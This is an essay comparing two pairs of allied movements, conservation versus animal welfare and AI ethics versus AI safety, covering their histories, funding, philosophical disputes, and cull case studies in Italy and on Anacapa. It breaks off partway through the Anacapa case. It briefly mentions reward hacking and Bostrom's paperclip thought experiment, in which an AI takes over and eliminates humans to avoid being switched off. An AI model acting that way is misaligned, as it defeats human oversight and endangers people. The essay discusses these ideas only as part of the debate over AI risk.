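# How allied movements split and what reconciles them: conservation and animal welfare, AI ethics and AI safety

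## The four movements and what they share

Conservation biologists work to prevent the loss of species and ecosystems, and they value populations and natural processes. The animal welfare movement, including groups that believe animals have rights, aims to reduce the suffering of individual animals. Both movements defend animals, but for more than forty years they have fought over when people may kill some animals to save others and whose priorities should come first.

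Artificial intelligence (AI) has a younger pair of allied movements. AI ethics is the research and advocacy community that works on the harms of AI systems already in use, in areas such as bias, accountability and labour. AI safety is the community that works to prevent catastrophe, misuse of advanced AI and loss of control over it. Both want AI restrained, but members of each have argued that the other is working on the wrong problem or taking the wrong approach to the right one.

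### Conservation biology and animal welfare

Animal welfare is the much older cause. On 16 June 1824, 22 people met at Old Slaughter's Coffee House in London and formed what became the Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals (RSPCA). Two years earlier, one of them, Richard Martin, had helped pass the first law protecting animals, according to the RSPCA's *Our history*. The movement has since campaigned on bear baiting, slaughterhouse standards, cosmetics testing and wild animals in circuses. It now includes large charities with inspectors and volunteers, and an animal rights wing whose theory the philosophers Peter Singer and Tom Regan began to develop in the 1970s. Welfare charities generally accept that people keep and use animals, provided they treat them humanely, while rights advocates generally want to end the status of animals as property.

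The public provides most of the RSPCA's income. The Charity Commission's register entry, *Royal Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Animals*, lists income of £152.5 million for 2024, including £133.9 million from donations and legacies and £13,520 from government grants.

Conservation biology became an organised field on 8 May 1985, when people attending a conference in Ann Arbor, Michigan, agreed by acclamation to found the Society for Conservation Biology. Its journal followed in May 1987, according to the society's *History of the Society*. The society now has more than 4,000 members, including professionals, students and organisations. One of the beliefs it sets out in *A Globalized Approach* is that extinctions caused by humans are unacceptable.

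*What Is Conservation Biology?* (Soulé, 1985), the paper that laid out the field's aims, named the World Wildlife Fund, the US National Science Foundation, the New York Zoological Society and the Smithsonian Institution as supporters of its field work. Hunters also fund wildlife management. In some US states, hunting licence fees and gun sales supply most conservation funding, according to *Can Conservation Be Compassionate?* (van Deelen, 2023), which hurts wildlife agencies' standing with people who oppose hunting.

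Much of the fighting is about culling, which means killing some or all of an animal population to reach a management goal. The targets are often invasive species, which people have brought to places where they spread and harm native life. On some oceanic islands, for example, conservationists eradicate rodents that eat seabird chicks. *What is conservation?*, an essay in the magazine *Current Conservation*, defends such killing where it is the only way to save a species, but adds that conservationists should do it "with a heavy heart" and may sometimes decide to give up the conservation goal instead.

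Two positions try to reconcile the aims. Compassionate conservation holds that conservation should not deliberately kill sentient animals, and its supporters sum it up as "first, do no harm". Conservation welfare uses animal welfare science to measure suffering in conservation and try to reduce it, but accepts some killing. The two can be hard to tell apart in practice. Michael Nelson, an environmental ethicist at Oregon State University, told van Deelen that compassionate conservation does not necessarily forbid all killing, and that its point is more to make scientists face how they feel about killing.

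The conservation and animal welfare movements agree that habitat destruction is harmful, because clearing a forest kills the animals that live there and also pushes their species towards extinction. In 2017 the conservation group WWF-Australia and the animal charity RSPCA Queensland published a joint report, *Tree-clearing* (Taylor, Booth and Paterson, 2017), which estimated that clearing in Queensland killed about 34 million native mammals, birds and reptiles a year. The report also pointed out that someone could kill thousands of wild animals by bulldozing trees without being punished, but could be prosecuted for shooting one without a permit.

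A sequel, *The ongoing animal welfare crisis from deforestation in Australia* (Taylor, Paterson and Derkley 2024), estimated that an average of about 100 million animals a year were in the path of clearing across Queensland and New South Wales. It attributed 90% of the cleared land to livestock pasture. The later total adds a second state, and Queensland had meanwhile adopted a more sensitive way of detecting clearing, so the rise from the earlier total does not show that the number of animals affected tripled. Both totals also rest on estimates of how many animals live on each hectare, and reptiles make up around nine-tenths of each total. A critic could fairly dispute the numbers, but the harm itself is common ground.

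### AI ethics and AI safety

AI ethics and AI safety both took definite shape from the mid-2010s, as organisations began to put AI systems to practical use. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, trace AI ethics to older research on how algorithms affect society, which grew once deployed systems began to cause visible harm. The two main AI ethics conferences, the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society and the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, both date from 2018 (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2026, *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*).

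People in AI ethics tend to see a harmful system as the product of the institutions and history behind it, and they ask whose interests it serves. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) describes how they therefore look for remedies beyond the code, such as regulation or giving the people affected a say in the design. Philanthropic foundations pay for some of the work. In October 2025, ten of them, including the Ford, Mellon and Doris Duke foundations, committed $500 million over five years to the Humanity AI initiative (Mellon Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500M to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*, 2025). The foundations' interests also include the arts, education and security, so AI ethics will receive only part of that sum.

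AI safety began with a worry about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI far more capable than people could pose such a risk. In 2016 *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* turned this worry into a technical agenda, as Roytburg and Miller recount. One of its five problems was reward hacking, in which a system finds a way to score well without doing what its designers intended. The community's members work in AI companies, universities and independent labs, and many have ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. AI safety has no peer-reviewed conference of its own, and much of its research comes out as preprints and blog posts.

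Funding for AI safety has grown quickly. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). Governments and AI companies also contribute. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, runs a £27 million research programme on alignment, the problem of getting AI to follow human intent. The programme's backers include Amazon Web Services and the AI developer Anthropic.

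The labels "AI ethics" and "AI safety" do not fit everyone. Bo and colleagues sorted the 93 researchers they surveyed into technical, sociotechnical, governance and normative work, because some disciplines fall outside both camps. AI safety has also widened to include governance, partly in response to its critics.

Each camp has a short argument against the other. The distraction argument, which comes from AI ethics, is that focusing on future catastrophe takes attention and money from present harms. Roytburg and Miller set beside it a complaint from engineers, the "scoping argument", that calls for justice or inclusivity are hard to turn into instructions for building a model.

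The clearest concern that AI ethics and AI safety share is that AI companies answer to almost nobody outside. Roytburg and Miller note that the largest firms keep pushing towards more general AI with few structural checks on how they weigh safety or ethics. AI ethics researchers worry that someone wronged by an AI system may find no one legally responsible, while AI safety researchers worry that a company can build something dangerous that outsiders cannot inspect. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared 3,555 papers from the two fields and found concerns about poor transparency and inadequate governance in both.

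### Three meanings of reconciliation

People who call for two movements to reconcile may want different things. Some want the two to merge into one community with common aims and institutions. Roytburg and Miller lean this way, since they hope for a single coherent discipline that joins the guarantees of safety research to the moral commitments of ethics research. Compassionate conservation is probably the closest thing to a merger between conservation and animal welfare, because its supporters deny that the two movements' aims really conflict.

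In a working agreement, the parties settle on a rule or an action and keep their different reasons for it. WWF-Australia could object to tree-clearing because it drives species extinct, and RSPCA Queensland because it hurts animals, but both could ask for the same law. In a peaceful separation, each movement does its own work and stops attacking the other. Soulé recommended something like this in 1985, when he wrote that conservation and animal welfare should remain politically separate.

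Merger is not necessarily the best of these. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh argue that merging the two AI communities may not be feasible, because they have different priorities and funders, and may not be desirable, because a forced merger could dilute two useful lines of inquiry. They would rather see the camps work jointly on particular problems and leave open the disagreements that nobody can resolve, which is close to a working agreement.

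They also describe several drawbacks of separation. Questions that lie between the fields go unanswered, and each field reinvents what the other already knows. Where people refuse to engage, crude views of the other side go unchallenged. This can feed hardening, in which a disagreement about a decision becomes a mark of group membership. Separation is therefore peaceful only if the groups have stopped treating each other as opponents, which silence alone does not establish.

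### How to judge a bridging effort

A bridging effort is a deliberate attempt to get members of two opposed groups to work or decide together. It may be a workshop, a joint campaign or joint fact-finding, in which both sides design research on a disputed fact or agree in advance to accept its results. Good attendance and warm statements are poor evidence that an effort has worked. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe conferences and standards meetings where both AI camps take part but talk past each other.

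What people do afterwards is better evidence. They may change a policy, stop lawsuits or public attacks, or work together again. Which of these signs matter depends on the outcome. Two groups that have separated peacefully will have stopped their attacks but may never share a project, while a working agreement that changes no policy has achieved little.

Each sign can also mislead. Queensland reformed its tree-clearing law in 2018, the year after the joint report, but the timing does not prove that the report caused the reform, and Taylor and colleagues concluded in 2024 that little had improved for wild animals since 2017. Lawsuits may stop because one side has lost or run out of money. Renewed cooperation is stronger evidence of reconciliation, because it takes each party's time and may hurt its standing with its own supporters. The Queensland effort did well on that sign. Martin Taylor,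 who had been WWF-Australia's scientist on the first report, and Mandy Paterson of RSPCA Queensland wrote the second one with a new colleague. This is only a modest test of reconciliation, though, because the subject had never divided their movements.

### Why compare them

The dispute between conservation and animal welfare has lasted long enough that some attempts to bridge it have visibly succeeded or failed. The dispute between AI ethics and AI safety is much younger, and the people in it are now choosing whom to work with. If the same mechanisms drive both disputes, the older one offers evidence that isn't yet available from the younger one.

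Current Conservation's essay defines conservation by its concern with irrecoverable loss, as opposed to temporary harm. Existential risk likewise concerns what humanity could never get back. Conservation biology and AI safety both give great weight to such losses, while animal welfare and AI ethics more often start from harm to particular beings in the present. We would therefore expect each pair to disagree about priorities, even among people who dislike the same things.

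The likeness may still be superficial. Conservationists sometimes kill animals that the welfare movement defends, and nothing in AI safety is as stark as that. The nearest equivalent may be a dispute over a rule, such as whether to restrict open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Biologists have also documented many extinctions, whereas an AI catastrophe on the scale that people in AI safety fear has not happened. People harmed by AI can speak for themselves, but animals cannot. The comparison may hold for some mechanisms and fail for others, so each mechanism should be tested against the record of each dispute.

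### Timeline

| Date | Conservation and animal welfare | AI ethics and AI safety |
|---|---|---|
| 1824 | Founding of the society that became the RSPCA | |
| 1985 | Founding of the Society for Conservation Biology; Soulé's paper | |
| 1987 | First issue of *Conservation Biology* | |
| 2010 | First compassionate conservation conference, Oxford | |
| 2016 | | *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* |
| 2017 | Joint report on tree-clearing in Queensland | |
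| 2018 | Statement of compassionate conservation's principles in *Conservation Biology* | First meetings of the two main AI ethics conferences |
| 2019 | Critique of compassionate conservation by 35 ecologists | |
| 2023 | | Open letter calling for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems |
| 2024 | Second report on clearing, covering two Australian states | |
| 2025 | | First conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI |

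## What each side counts as a harm

Two allied movements may split because they value different things, though this difference need not cause conflict on its own. Conservationists and animal advocates both oppose tree-clearing, which harms both populations and individuals. They conflict over actions that protect a population by killing or hurting individuals.

Soulé argued in 1985 that it was neither necessary nor desirable for conservation biology to extend its concern about the extinction of populations to the suffering and early death of their members. He accepted that this step might seem logical, but held that conservation protects natural processes, "not the welfare of individuals". Evolution works through hunger, disease and predation, so it could not continue without suffering. Rescuing an abandoned fledgling may be kind, but it does nothing for the species unless the bird belongs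 to a very small population that its genes might help to survive.

Soulé also thought nature reserves would need measures such as culling and eradication for as long as people kept disturbing them. He didn't dismiss cruelty, but he thought any duties people had to individual animals came from somewhere other than conservation.

If Soulé was right, conservationists have no reason to object to most of what animal charities do, such as nursing a wounded rabbit. Both groups would want to nurse a sick condor if only a few dozen condors remained. They clash when the rabbit is eating the last of a rare plant, or when there are so many deer that a forest can't regrow. According to a 2018 post on the Blog of the APA (American Philosophical Association), many conservationists support regulated deer hunts, while animal welfare advocates prefer methods that do not kill.

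### The case for incompatibility

Some philosophers thought the conflict went much deeper. The best-known argument for this view is in J. Baird Callicott's 1980 essay *Animal Liberation*. Callicott started from the "land ethic" of the American conservationist Aldo Leopold, who judged actions by whether they help to keep the "biotic community" (the animals, plants, soils and waters of a place) whole, stable and beautiful. Callicott concluded that an individual's value depends on what it contributes to this community.

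On this view, shooting a deer may be a duty where deer are destroying their surroundings. A honey bee has a stronger claim on us than a rabbit because so much else depends on bees, even though the rabbit has the richer mental life. A single deer's value is inversely proportional to the number of deer. Taken literally, this means that if there were a thousand lynx and a million deer, one lynx would count for as much as a thousand deer. People who measure harm only by pain have no such reason to favour rare animals, and Callicott thought that, to be consistent, they should regard the lynx as a cruel murderer.

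He went further and said he saw "nothing wrong with pain", which he considered useful information for the animal that feels it. He also called farm animals "living artifacts" and gave their welfare very low priority. Few animal advocates could be environmentalists if that required accepting all of these views.

But one serious weakness of the argument is that it applies to people too. There were more than four billion humans in 1980, and Callicott suggested that there should perhaps be about twice as many of us as there are bears. The animal rights philosopher Tom Regan replied in 1983 that an ethic which sacrifices individuals to the greater biotic good was "environmental fascism". Most conservationists would not accept that a human life matters less as the population grows, so they need some other principle besides the good of the whole. If they accept such a principle for humans, they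 need a reason not to accept one for other animals.

Another weakness is that Callicott used Leopold's ethic to judge what counts as environmental, so anyone who cares about forests because animals live in them is excluded by definition. Jamieson (1998), in *Animal Liberation is an Environmental Ethic*, objected that calling one ethic better than the other requires an argument. He also thought the differences within each camp were as deep as those between them.

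*Animal Liberation and Environmental Ethics* (Sagoff, 1984) makes what I think most readers will find a better argument that the two causes are incompatible, though it takes no side on which is right. Nearly everyone agrees that people should not be cruel to animals, but this has little bearing on wild animals that nobody is mistreating. Animal liberation goes further. In its stronger form, which Sagoff attributes to Peter Singer, it holds that we are obliged to relieve suffering, whatever caused it, wherever we can do so without unreasonable sacrifice.

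Most animal suffering happens in the wild. Sagoff quoted an estimate that a lioness might have 20 cubs in her lifetime and a mouse 1,000 young. If their numbers stay level, on average only one of these offspring survives to replace each parent, and most of the others die of hunger, cold, disease or predation. So people who want to reduce animal suffering should start with wild animals. Sagoff jokingly proposed that governments feed them surplus grain laced with contraceptives, heat their dens and turn national parks into farms. He argued that a follower of Singer has to take this proposal seriously even though an environmentalist has to find it absurd, and concluded that "environmentalists cannot be animal liberationists".

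Followers of Regan might answer that they defend rights rather than add up suffering. Sagoff replied that only individuals can have rights. A whale gains no new rights when its species becomes endangered, so the duty to save species must rest on something else. Regan had suggested that if people respected the rights of every animal in a community, the community would survive. Sagoff called this an empirical question and thought the answer was no. The example of introduced predators seems to support him, since people could respect the rights of every animal on an island and still lose its birds to those predators.

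The part about wild suffering is easier to resist. The philosopher Jennifer Everett denies that people who care about animal welfare must protect the rabbit from the fox. Anderson (2005) offers one reason in *Animal Rights and the Values of Nonhuman Life*. She argues that a right to food and protection comes with membership of a society, whose other members must provide them. Pets, farm animals and zoo animals belong to human society, but wild dolphins do not. People might feed starving dolphins out of sympathy, but the dolphins have no right to be fed. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their effect on total wellbeing, can't use this reply. Singer's followers could still say that a project on Sagoff's scale would probably do more harm than good, but that is a practical objection, and better technology might remove it.

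### Attempts at a common theory

The philosopher Mary Anne Warren tried to keep both kinds of value by proposing several moral principles, some of which give moral standing to individuals and some to wholes such as species. She held that animals have rights, but weaker ones than humans have. According to a summary from Oxford University Press, she thought that Regan had not explained what gives an animal its "inherent value", and that his theory required a sharp line between animals with and without rights, which nobody knows how to draw.

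Weak rights leave room for compromise, since a rat's right to life could count for something and still give way when a species is at stake. Warren's principles don't specify how to weigh animals against species, so two people could accept all of them and still disagree about how many rats may be killed to save a bird species. Still, people can bargain over weights more easily than over whether animals or species matter at all. Anderson similarly finds some truth in animal welfare, animal rights and environmentalism, but thinks none of them has produced a rule that does justice to all the values involved.

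Callicott wanted a single theory. In "Back Together Again" (1988), he took back much of his earlier essay and urged the two sides to stop squabbling and fight their common enemies. Jamieson reports that when Callicott reprinted his work, the earlier essay was the one he would most have liked to revise or censor.

In the new theory, our duties come from the communities we belong to. Each of us belongs to a family, a country and the human race. We also belong to what the philosopher Mary Midgley called the mixed community of people and domestic animals, and to Leopold's biotic community. We owe farm animals care because of their long relationship with people. Our duties to wild animals are mainly duties to the ecosystems they live in.

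Callicott (1998), in *'Back Together Again' Again*, gave two rules for cases where these duties conflict. Duties to closer and older communities come before duties to more distant ones, but duties that protect stronger interests come before duties that protect weaker ones. He applied the rules to a case from the philosopher Gary Varner, in which saving the spotted owl would put 10,000 loggers out of work. The first rule favors the loggers, but the second favors the owl, because it faces extinction while the loggers face a loss of income for which others could compensate them.

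This is probably the right answer about the owl, but the argument for it is shaky. Elsewhere in the same article, Callicott insists that species and ecosystems have no interests. If so, it is hard to see what interest could outweigh the loggers' interest in their jobs, unless it is that of the individual owls. The theory also unites the two movements mostly on conservation's terms. Callicott would let people eat animals from old-fashioned farms if the farmers cared for them well and slaughtered them painlessly, which offers little to someone who believes that animals have a right not to be killed.

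Jamieson tried to build an environmental ethic out of concern for animals. He gave primary value to creatures that can suffer or enjoy their lives, and derivative value to rivers, forests and species, which matter because of their place in those creatures' lives. He thought derivative value can be large, and gave the example of Churchill, who may have been right to move works of art out of wartime London even though the resources might have saved lives. People can love a painting for its own sake, even though paintings would have no value in a world without minds, and an animal advocate can love a wild river in the same way.

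Jamieson also thought the split was partly social. Animal ethicists had mostly trained in mainstream English-speaking philosophy, while environmental ethicists often had not. Many people belonged to both kinds of organisation and felt no tension. This doesn't refute Sagoff, since people can comfortably hold inconsistent beliefs, but it suggests the inconsistency seldom matters in practice. Producing beef, for example, harms cattle and destroys forests.

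Callicott agreed that the movements were natural allies. In 1980 he had argued that universal vegetarianism would probably be an ecological catastrophe, because the same land could then support more people. By 1998 he wanted the law to require vegetarianism, again for ecological reasons. The biggest change was in his view of the facts.

He still had two objections to Jamieson's theory. The first was that concern for animals is not a reason to prefer one kind of environment, since deer do well on the fresh growth after loggers clear an old forest and spotted owls do not. The second was that Jamieson had not explained when derivative value should outweigh primary value. This objection is central because a cull is such a case. Jamieson admitted that he could not resolve the hard cases about culling, and pointed out only that the sides are less clearly divided than they look. Varner, for example,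 writes as an animal liberationist but accepts hunting that aims to help the hunted species as a whole or its ecosystem.

### An island with rats

An invented example shows where the remaining disagreement lies. An island has 10,000 rats, which kill 20,000 seabird chicks a year. The birds breed nowhere else and will die out if this continues. Rats are common elsewhere. A conservation agency proposes to poison all the rats in a single cull.

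The cull passes the test of species survival easily, since it saves the birds and costs the world no species.

To score the cull by total suffering, suppose that a poisoned rat suffers six units and a chick killed by a rat suffers one. The cull then causes 60,000 units of suffering once and prevents 20,000 units every year. It breaks even after three years, and after ten years it has prevented 140,000 more units than it caused. However, Sagoff's point about wild animals applies here, because many of the rescued chicks will die young anyway. If half of them starve and suffer as much as they would have from a rat, the cull prevents only 10,000 units a year and takes six years to break even. A full utilitarian sum would also include the pleasures that the animals lose or gain, and the painful deaths that many of the rats would have had without the poison.

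The answer is different if animals have a right not to be killed. People would kill 10,000 animals that have done nothing wrong. The rats kill more, but they are not moral agents, so on Regan's view they do not violate the chicks' rights. Anderson explains that supporters of animal rights do not let the combined interests of others override a right, so it makes no difference to them whether the cull would save 20,000 chicks or 20 million.

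| Standard | Score for the single cull, over ten years | Verdict | What could change the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species survival | One species saved, none lost | For | Safe colonies of the same bird elsewhere |
| Total suffering | 60,000 units caused, 200,000 prevented | For | Having to repeat the cull every year |
| Right not to be killed | 10,000 animals killed by people | Against | A method that does not kill |

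So two of the three standards agree, and someone who wants to minimise animal suffering sides with the conservationists against someone who believes in animal rights. Anderson's descriptions help to explain why. Conservationists treat individual animals as replaceable because they care about the population, and utilitarians do so because they care about total welfare. Supporters of rights treat no animal as replaceable. The deepest split on the island is therefore between those who care about each animal's rights and those who care about totals, and it divides the animal welfare movement. It also roughly separates compassionate conservation from conservation welfare.

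The alliance is fragile, though. If a few rats survived the poison and bred, the agency might have to kill 10,000 every year. It would then cause 60,000 units of suffering a year to prevent 20,000, and the utilitarian would oppose the cull. If the rats ate a rare plant instead of the chicks, only the conservationists would support the cull, because the plant can't suffer and has no rights, so both kinds of animal advocate would oppose it. Anderson's real example is rabbits in Australia, which are driving plant species to extinction.

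A supporter of rights might also have to account for the harm to the chicks. If people brought the rats to the island, they are partly responsible for what the rats do there. That is a reason to help the birds, but it doesn't necessarily permit killing the rats. Fertility control might satisfy everyone if it worked before the birds died out. Anderson denies that rats in people's houses have a right to life, because people can't make peace with them or live apart from them. That argument hardly applies to rats on an uninhabited island.

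### What AI ethics and AI safety disagree about

The AI ethics and AI safety communities both have reason to object to some harms from AI, as conservationists and animal welfare advocates do to tree-clearing. A company that releases a powerful system without testing it may hurt people straight away and also make a catastrophe more likely. The two communities disagree mainly about which harms deserve the most attention. This disagreement rests on four questions, some of which evidence could settle further than others.

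People with the same values can have very different priorities if they disagree about a factual question, the probability of catastrophe. Suppose two people both rank dangers by the number of deaths they expect. One thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that AI will kill all eight billion of us, and the other thinks the chance is 1 in 10 million. The first expects eight million deaths and the second expects 800. Nobody can measure this probability the way biologists can count chicks. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, notes that estimates for unprecedented events have to rely on scarce or unreliable data and on subjective judgement. People also use the word "risk" for different things, including a bad event, its cause, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity, so some of the disagreement may be about the meaning of the word.

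People can disagree about how soon dangerous systems will arrive, which is a factual question, and events will eventually prove some of them wrong. But they can also disagree about how much the future matters. Some existential risk researchers count the loss of everything later generations might have achieved as part of the harm of extinction. Someone who gives no weight to people who may never be born would still think extinction terrible, but would see less reason to put it far above every other harm.

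The question of who is harmed is also partly one of evidence and partly one of values. Researchers can find out which groups a hiring or policing system treats unfairly, but evidence can't tell us whether a wrong done to people who already suffer discrimination should come before a small risk to everybody. This disagreement over priorities is the closest thing in AI to the split between rights and totals. One person may think that nobody should be wrongly jailed because of a faulty algorithm, however large the benefits to others, while someone who adds up expected harm will want to weigh the jailing against those benefits. This split only roughly matches the one between AI ethics and AI safety, because many people in AI ethics care about the scale of a harm, and many in AI safety think that companies have no right to risk other people's lives.

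The question of whose values count is mostly moral and political. Engineers who want an AI system to follow human intentions still have to choose whose intentions. Kasirzadeh suggests that values are one source of the divide. Prominent writers on existential risk often subscribe to effective altruism or to longtermism, which gives great weight to the far future, and some people working on ethical risks find these worldviews objectionable or irrelevant.

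Public figures often treat the difference as one of severity. Kasirzadeh cites a 2023 interview in which the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who had left Google to speak openly about existential risk, said that his concerns were different from those of the AI ethics researcher Timnit Gebru and that hers were not "existentially serious". His claim is true only if the harms that concern Gebru stay small and separate, which is a factual assumption.

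### Accumulative risk as a common theory

Kasirzadeh challenges this assumption. She calls the usual picture the "decisive hypothesis", in which an existential catastrophe is a sudden, large event, such as a takeover by an AI far more capable than people. In a thought experiment by Nick Bostrom, such an AI pursues the harmless-sounding goal of making paperclips and eliminates humans because they might switch it off.

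Her alternative, the accumulative hypothesis, is that smaller harms from AI build up and interact, gradually weakening the institutions that would help a society recover. Eventually a modest shock causes a permanent collapse. She compares this to climate change, where each emission is minor but together they may do irreversible damage.

Kasirzadeh borrows her method from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complicated system affect one another. A disturbance in one part spreads to others and grows through feedback, and past some threshold the whole system changes abruptly. She applies this to economic, political and military systems. For instance, more government surveillance may provoke resistance, which prompts still more surveillance and weakens democracy.

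Her main illustration is set in 2040. AI-made propaganda is so common that people can hardly hold a rational public debate, and criminals use networks of hacked household devices to attack power grids. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and states watch their citizens almost everywhere. Any one of these problems might be manageable alone, but together they are dangerous because each makes the others harder to fix.

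Kasirzadeh argues that the accumulative hypothesis can reconcile views of AI risk that seem incompatible. If she is right, someone who works on disinformation or surveillance may also be reducing existential risk, and someone who fears extinction has a reason to support that work. Callicott's 1988 theory also tried to fit two quarrelling groups into one scheme, but it did so by ranking duties. Kasirzadeh's hypothesis is a claim about causes, so it could turn out to be false.

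One objection is that a scenario can show a collapse is possible without showing it is likely. Societies have come through wars, depressions and epidemics, and a harm can be dreadful without being permanent. Climate scientists can measure carbon dioxide, but there is no comparable measure of how much strain a democracy can take. Kasirzadeh leaves others to work out the size of the critical thresholds, and her diagram of the two paths has no units of time. Her case is stronger as a reply to people who assume that small harms stay small than as a reason to expect disaster.

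Another objection is that Kasirzadeh's story does not fit the philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe, which requires a single decisive event and excludes a combination of events that is merely bad in total. Ord could treat the final shock in the story as the decisive event and the earlier harms as its background. Whatever the earlier harms are called, an AI safety researcher who accepted the story would have reason to work on them.

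People in AI ethics may have a more serious complaint. If present harms matter because they could add up to a catastrophe, their importance is derivative, in something like Jamieson's sense. But a man who is wrongly arrested because of a face-recognition error has suffered an injustice, even if it brings civilisation no closer to collapse. Kasirzadeh does not deny this, and she accepts that not every social or ethical risk has existential implications. Her theory therefore gives AI safety researchers no new reason to care about harms that have none.

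The theory also would not settle how to divide money or effort. Two people could both believe in accumulative and decisive risks and still disagree about whether to spend the next million dollars on protecting elections or on keeping control of advanced AI. They would need the kind of priority rule that Callicott asked Jamieson for, and applying it would require probabilities that nobody can yet measure.

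## Decisions that force a choice: culls, lawsuits and AI rules

People with different priorities can often divide the work. One charity buys woodland, another runs a wildlife hospital, and neither has to convince the other. They can't divide a decision about rats on a seabird island, because the agency in charge either poisons the rats or leaves them alone.

It is hard to compromise on an irreversible decision, because nobody can try it and then change course. It is harder still when the action works only if it is complete. Suppose a poison drop kills 99.9% of an island's 3,000 rats, leaving three. If their numbers then grow tenfold each year, there will be 3,000 again after three years. A compromise that spared half the rats would kill 1,500 animals, which animal advocates want to avoid, and still not achieve what the conservationists want.

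Sometimes one side can also block the action alone. An eradication needs years of money, permits and cooperation, but an objector may be able to stop it with a single court order. A group that expects to win this way has little reason to bargain. If the target animals are spreading, a long delay can help the objectors as much as winning would.

### Grey squirrels in Italy

In 1948 somebody released two pairs of American grey squirrels in a park near Turin. Greys compete for food with Europe's native red squirrel. Bertolino (2008), in *Introduction of the American grey squirrel (Sciurus carolinensis) in Europe*, explains that greys digest acorns better and steal many of the seeds that reds bury for the winter. Red squirrels then grow less, raise fewer young and eventually die out locally.

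In 1989, Italy's National Wildlife Institute recommended eradicating grey squirrels, but it did not propose a plan until 1996. The first step was a trial in Racconigi Park, a fenced estate of 150 hectares with about 350 grey squirrels. The institute wanted to find out whether people could remove them humanely and how much work it would take.

The institute first consulted animal groups. According to *Environmental wrongs and animal rights* (2015), a working paper on the case, they discussed neutering the squirrels or shipping them back to North America. The institute rejected both options, partly because of the cost, but agreed to trap the squirrels alive, check the traps often, anaesthetise the animals before killing them and have a vet supervise. Most of the groups then accepted the plan.

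The trial cull began in May 1997, according to its coordinator, Piero Genovesi (2000), in *The grey squirrel in Italy*. In about ten days the team caught 188 squirrels, more than half the estimated population, and the anaesthetic knocked each one out in under a minute. In June three animal rights groups took Genovesi and the institute's director to court for illegal hunting, cruelty to animals and damage to state property, and the cull stopped.

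The hunting charge depended on whether killing about 200 squirrels counted as wildlife research, which the institute could do, or pest control, which it could not itself carry out. The cruelty charge concerned two females that were still producing milk. In December 1999 a judge convicted both men of illegal hunting and cruelty and imposed penalties worth about $2,250. He cleared them of damaging state property, partly because a ministry official testified that the trial eradication was meant to protect state property, namely the red squirrels. An appeal court acquitted them of the remaining charges in July 2000.

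The objectors lost in court but got the outcome they wanted, because local authorities never went on to the full eradication. By 2000 the institute thought it was no longer feasible. *A grey future for Europe* (Bertolino, Cordero di Montezemolo and colleagues, 2014) maps the spread of greys in Piedmont, the region around Turin, from 220 square kilometres in 1990 to 881 in 2000 and 2,016 in 2010. By 2010 reds had vanished from 120 of the 194 two-kilometre-wide map squares where people had recorded them.

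It is less clear how much of this the lawsuit caused. Genovesi blames the opposition for the campaign's failure, and *Spread and attempted eradication of the grey squirrel (Sciurus carolinensis) in Italy* (Bertolino and Genovesi, 2003) reports that early results showed eradication was feasible. But in his 2000 paper Genovesi admits that the trial stopped too soon to estimate the effort that full removal would take. Removing squirrels from a fenced park is also much easier than removing them from hundreds of square kilometres of scattered woods. The government had already let seven years pass between the recommendation and the plan. The lawsuit certainly ended the chance to find out whether full removal was possible, though that chance was already shrinking.

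The objectors' moral case does not depend on any of this. Animal Ethics' *The massive killing of grey squirrels in Europe continues* (2014) argues that people kill greys only because of the species they belong to, and because people prefer certain species in certain places. On this view a red squirrel's life is worth no more than a grey's, and the greys are in Europe because people brought them there.

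The group also says the evidence that greys cause the reds' decline is inconclusive. That is hard to maintain in Piedmont. Bertolino and colleagues found no wood that had lost its reds without greys being present. Woodland area had not shrunk, and reds were spreading in other parts of northern Italy that had fragmented woods but no greys.

The objectors have a better factual argument about what was at stake. *Eurasian Red Squirrels (Sciurus vulgaris) in Wildlife Rehabilitation Centres* points out that the International Union for Conservation of Nature does not class the red squirrel as threatened. The cull would have protected the species in part of Italy, and perhaps later in France and Switzerland, but the species did not face imminent extinction. Grey squirrels also spread more slowly than forecast. A model that Genovesi cited predicted that they would colonise the Alps by 2007, but in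 2014 Bertolino and colleagues described them as still approaching the Alpine valleys.

A later project to control grey squirrels in three regions of northern Italy ran from 2010 to 2015 with a budget of €1.93 million, according to Regions4's *EC-SQUARE* (2019). Activists and some local communities delayed this project too. In one park in Genoa, managers avoided conflict by sterilising squirrels instead of killing them, but in Piedmont they could only try to limit numbers. Italy still has the only grey squirrel populations in continental Europe, according to the national management plan by Bertolino, La Morgia and Genovesi (2023), *Piano di gestione nazionale dello Scoiattolo grigio (Sciurus carolinensis)*.

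### Rats on Anacapa Island

Anacapa is a chain of three islets off southern California, covering about three square kilometres. Black rats arrived there before 1940 and ate the eggs and chicks of Xantus's murrelet, a rare seabird now called Scripps's murrelet. The US National Park Service first tried to control the rats with poison and traps on the eastern islet, but gave up in the early 1990s because the work would never have ended (Howald 2005).

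The service then planned to kill every rat by dropping grain pellets from a helicopter. The pellets would contain brodifacoum, a poison that stops blood from clotting. Nobody had spread rat poison from the air in North America before. Howald, Donlan and colleagues describe more than two years of preparation in *Eradication of black rats Rattus rattus from Anacapa Island*. The main difficulty was the Anacapa deer mouse, a subspecies that lives nowhere else and is as vulnerable to the poison as rats are. The team took hundreds of mice into captivity and treated the islets a year apart, so that wild mice would always survive somewhere.

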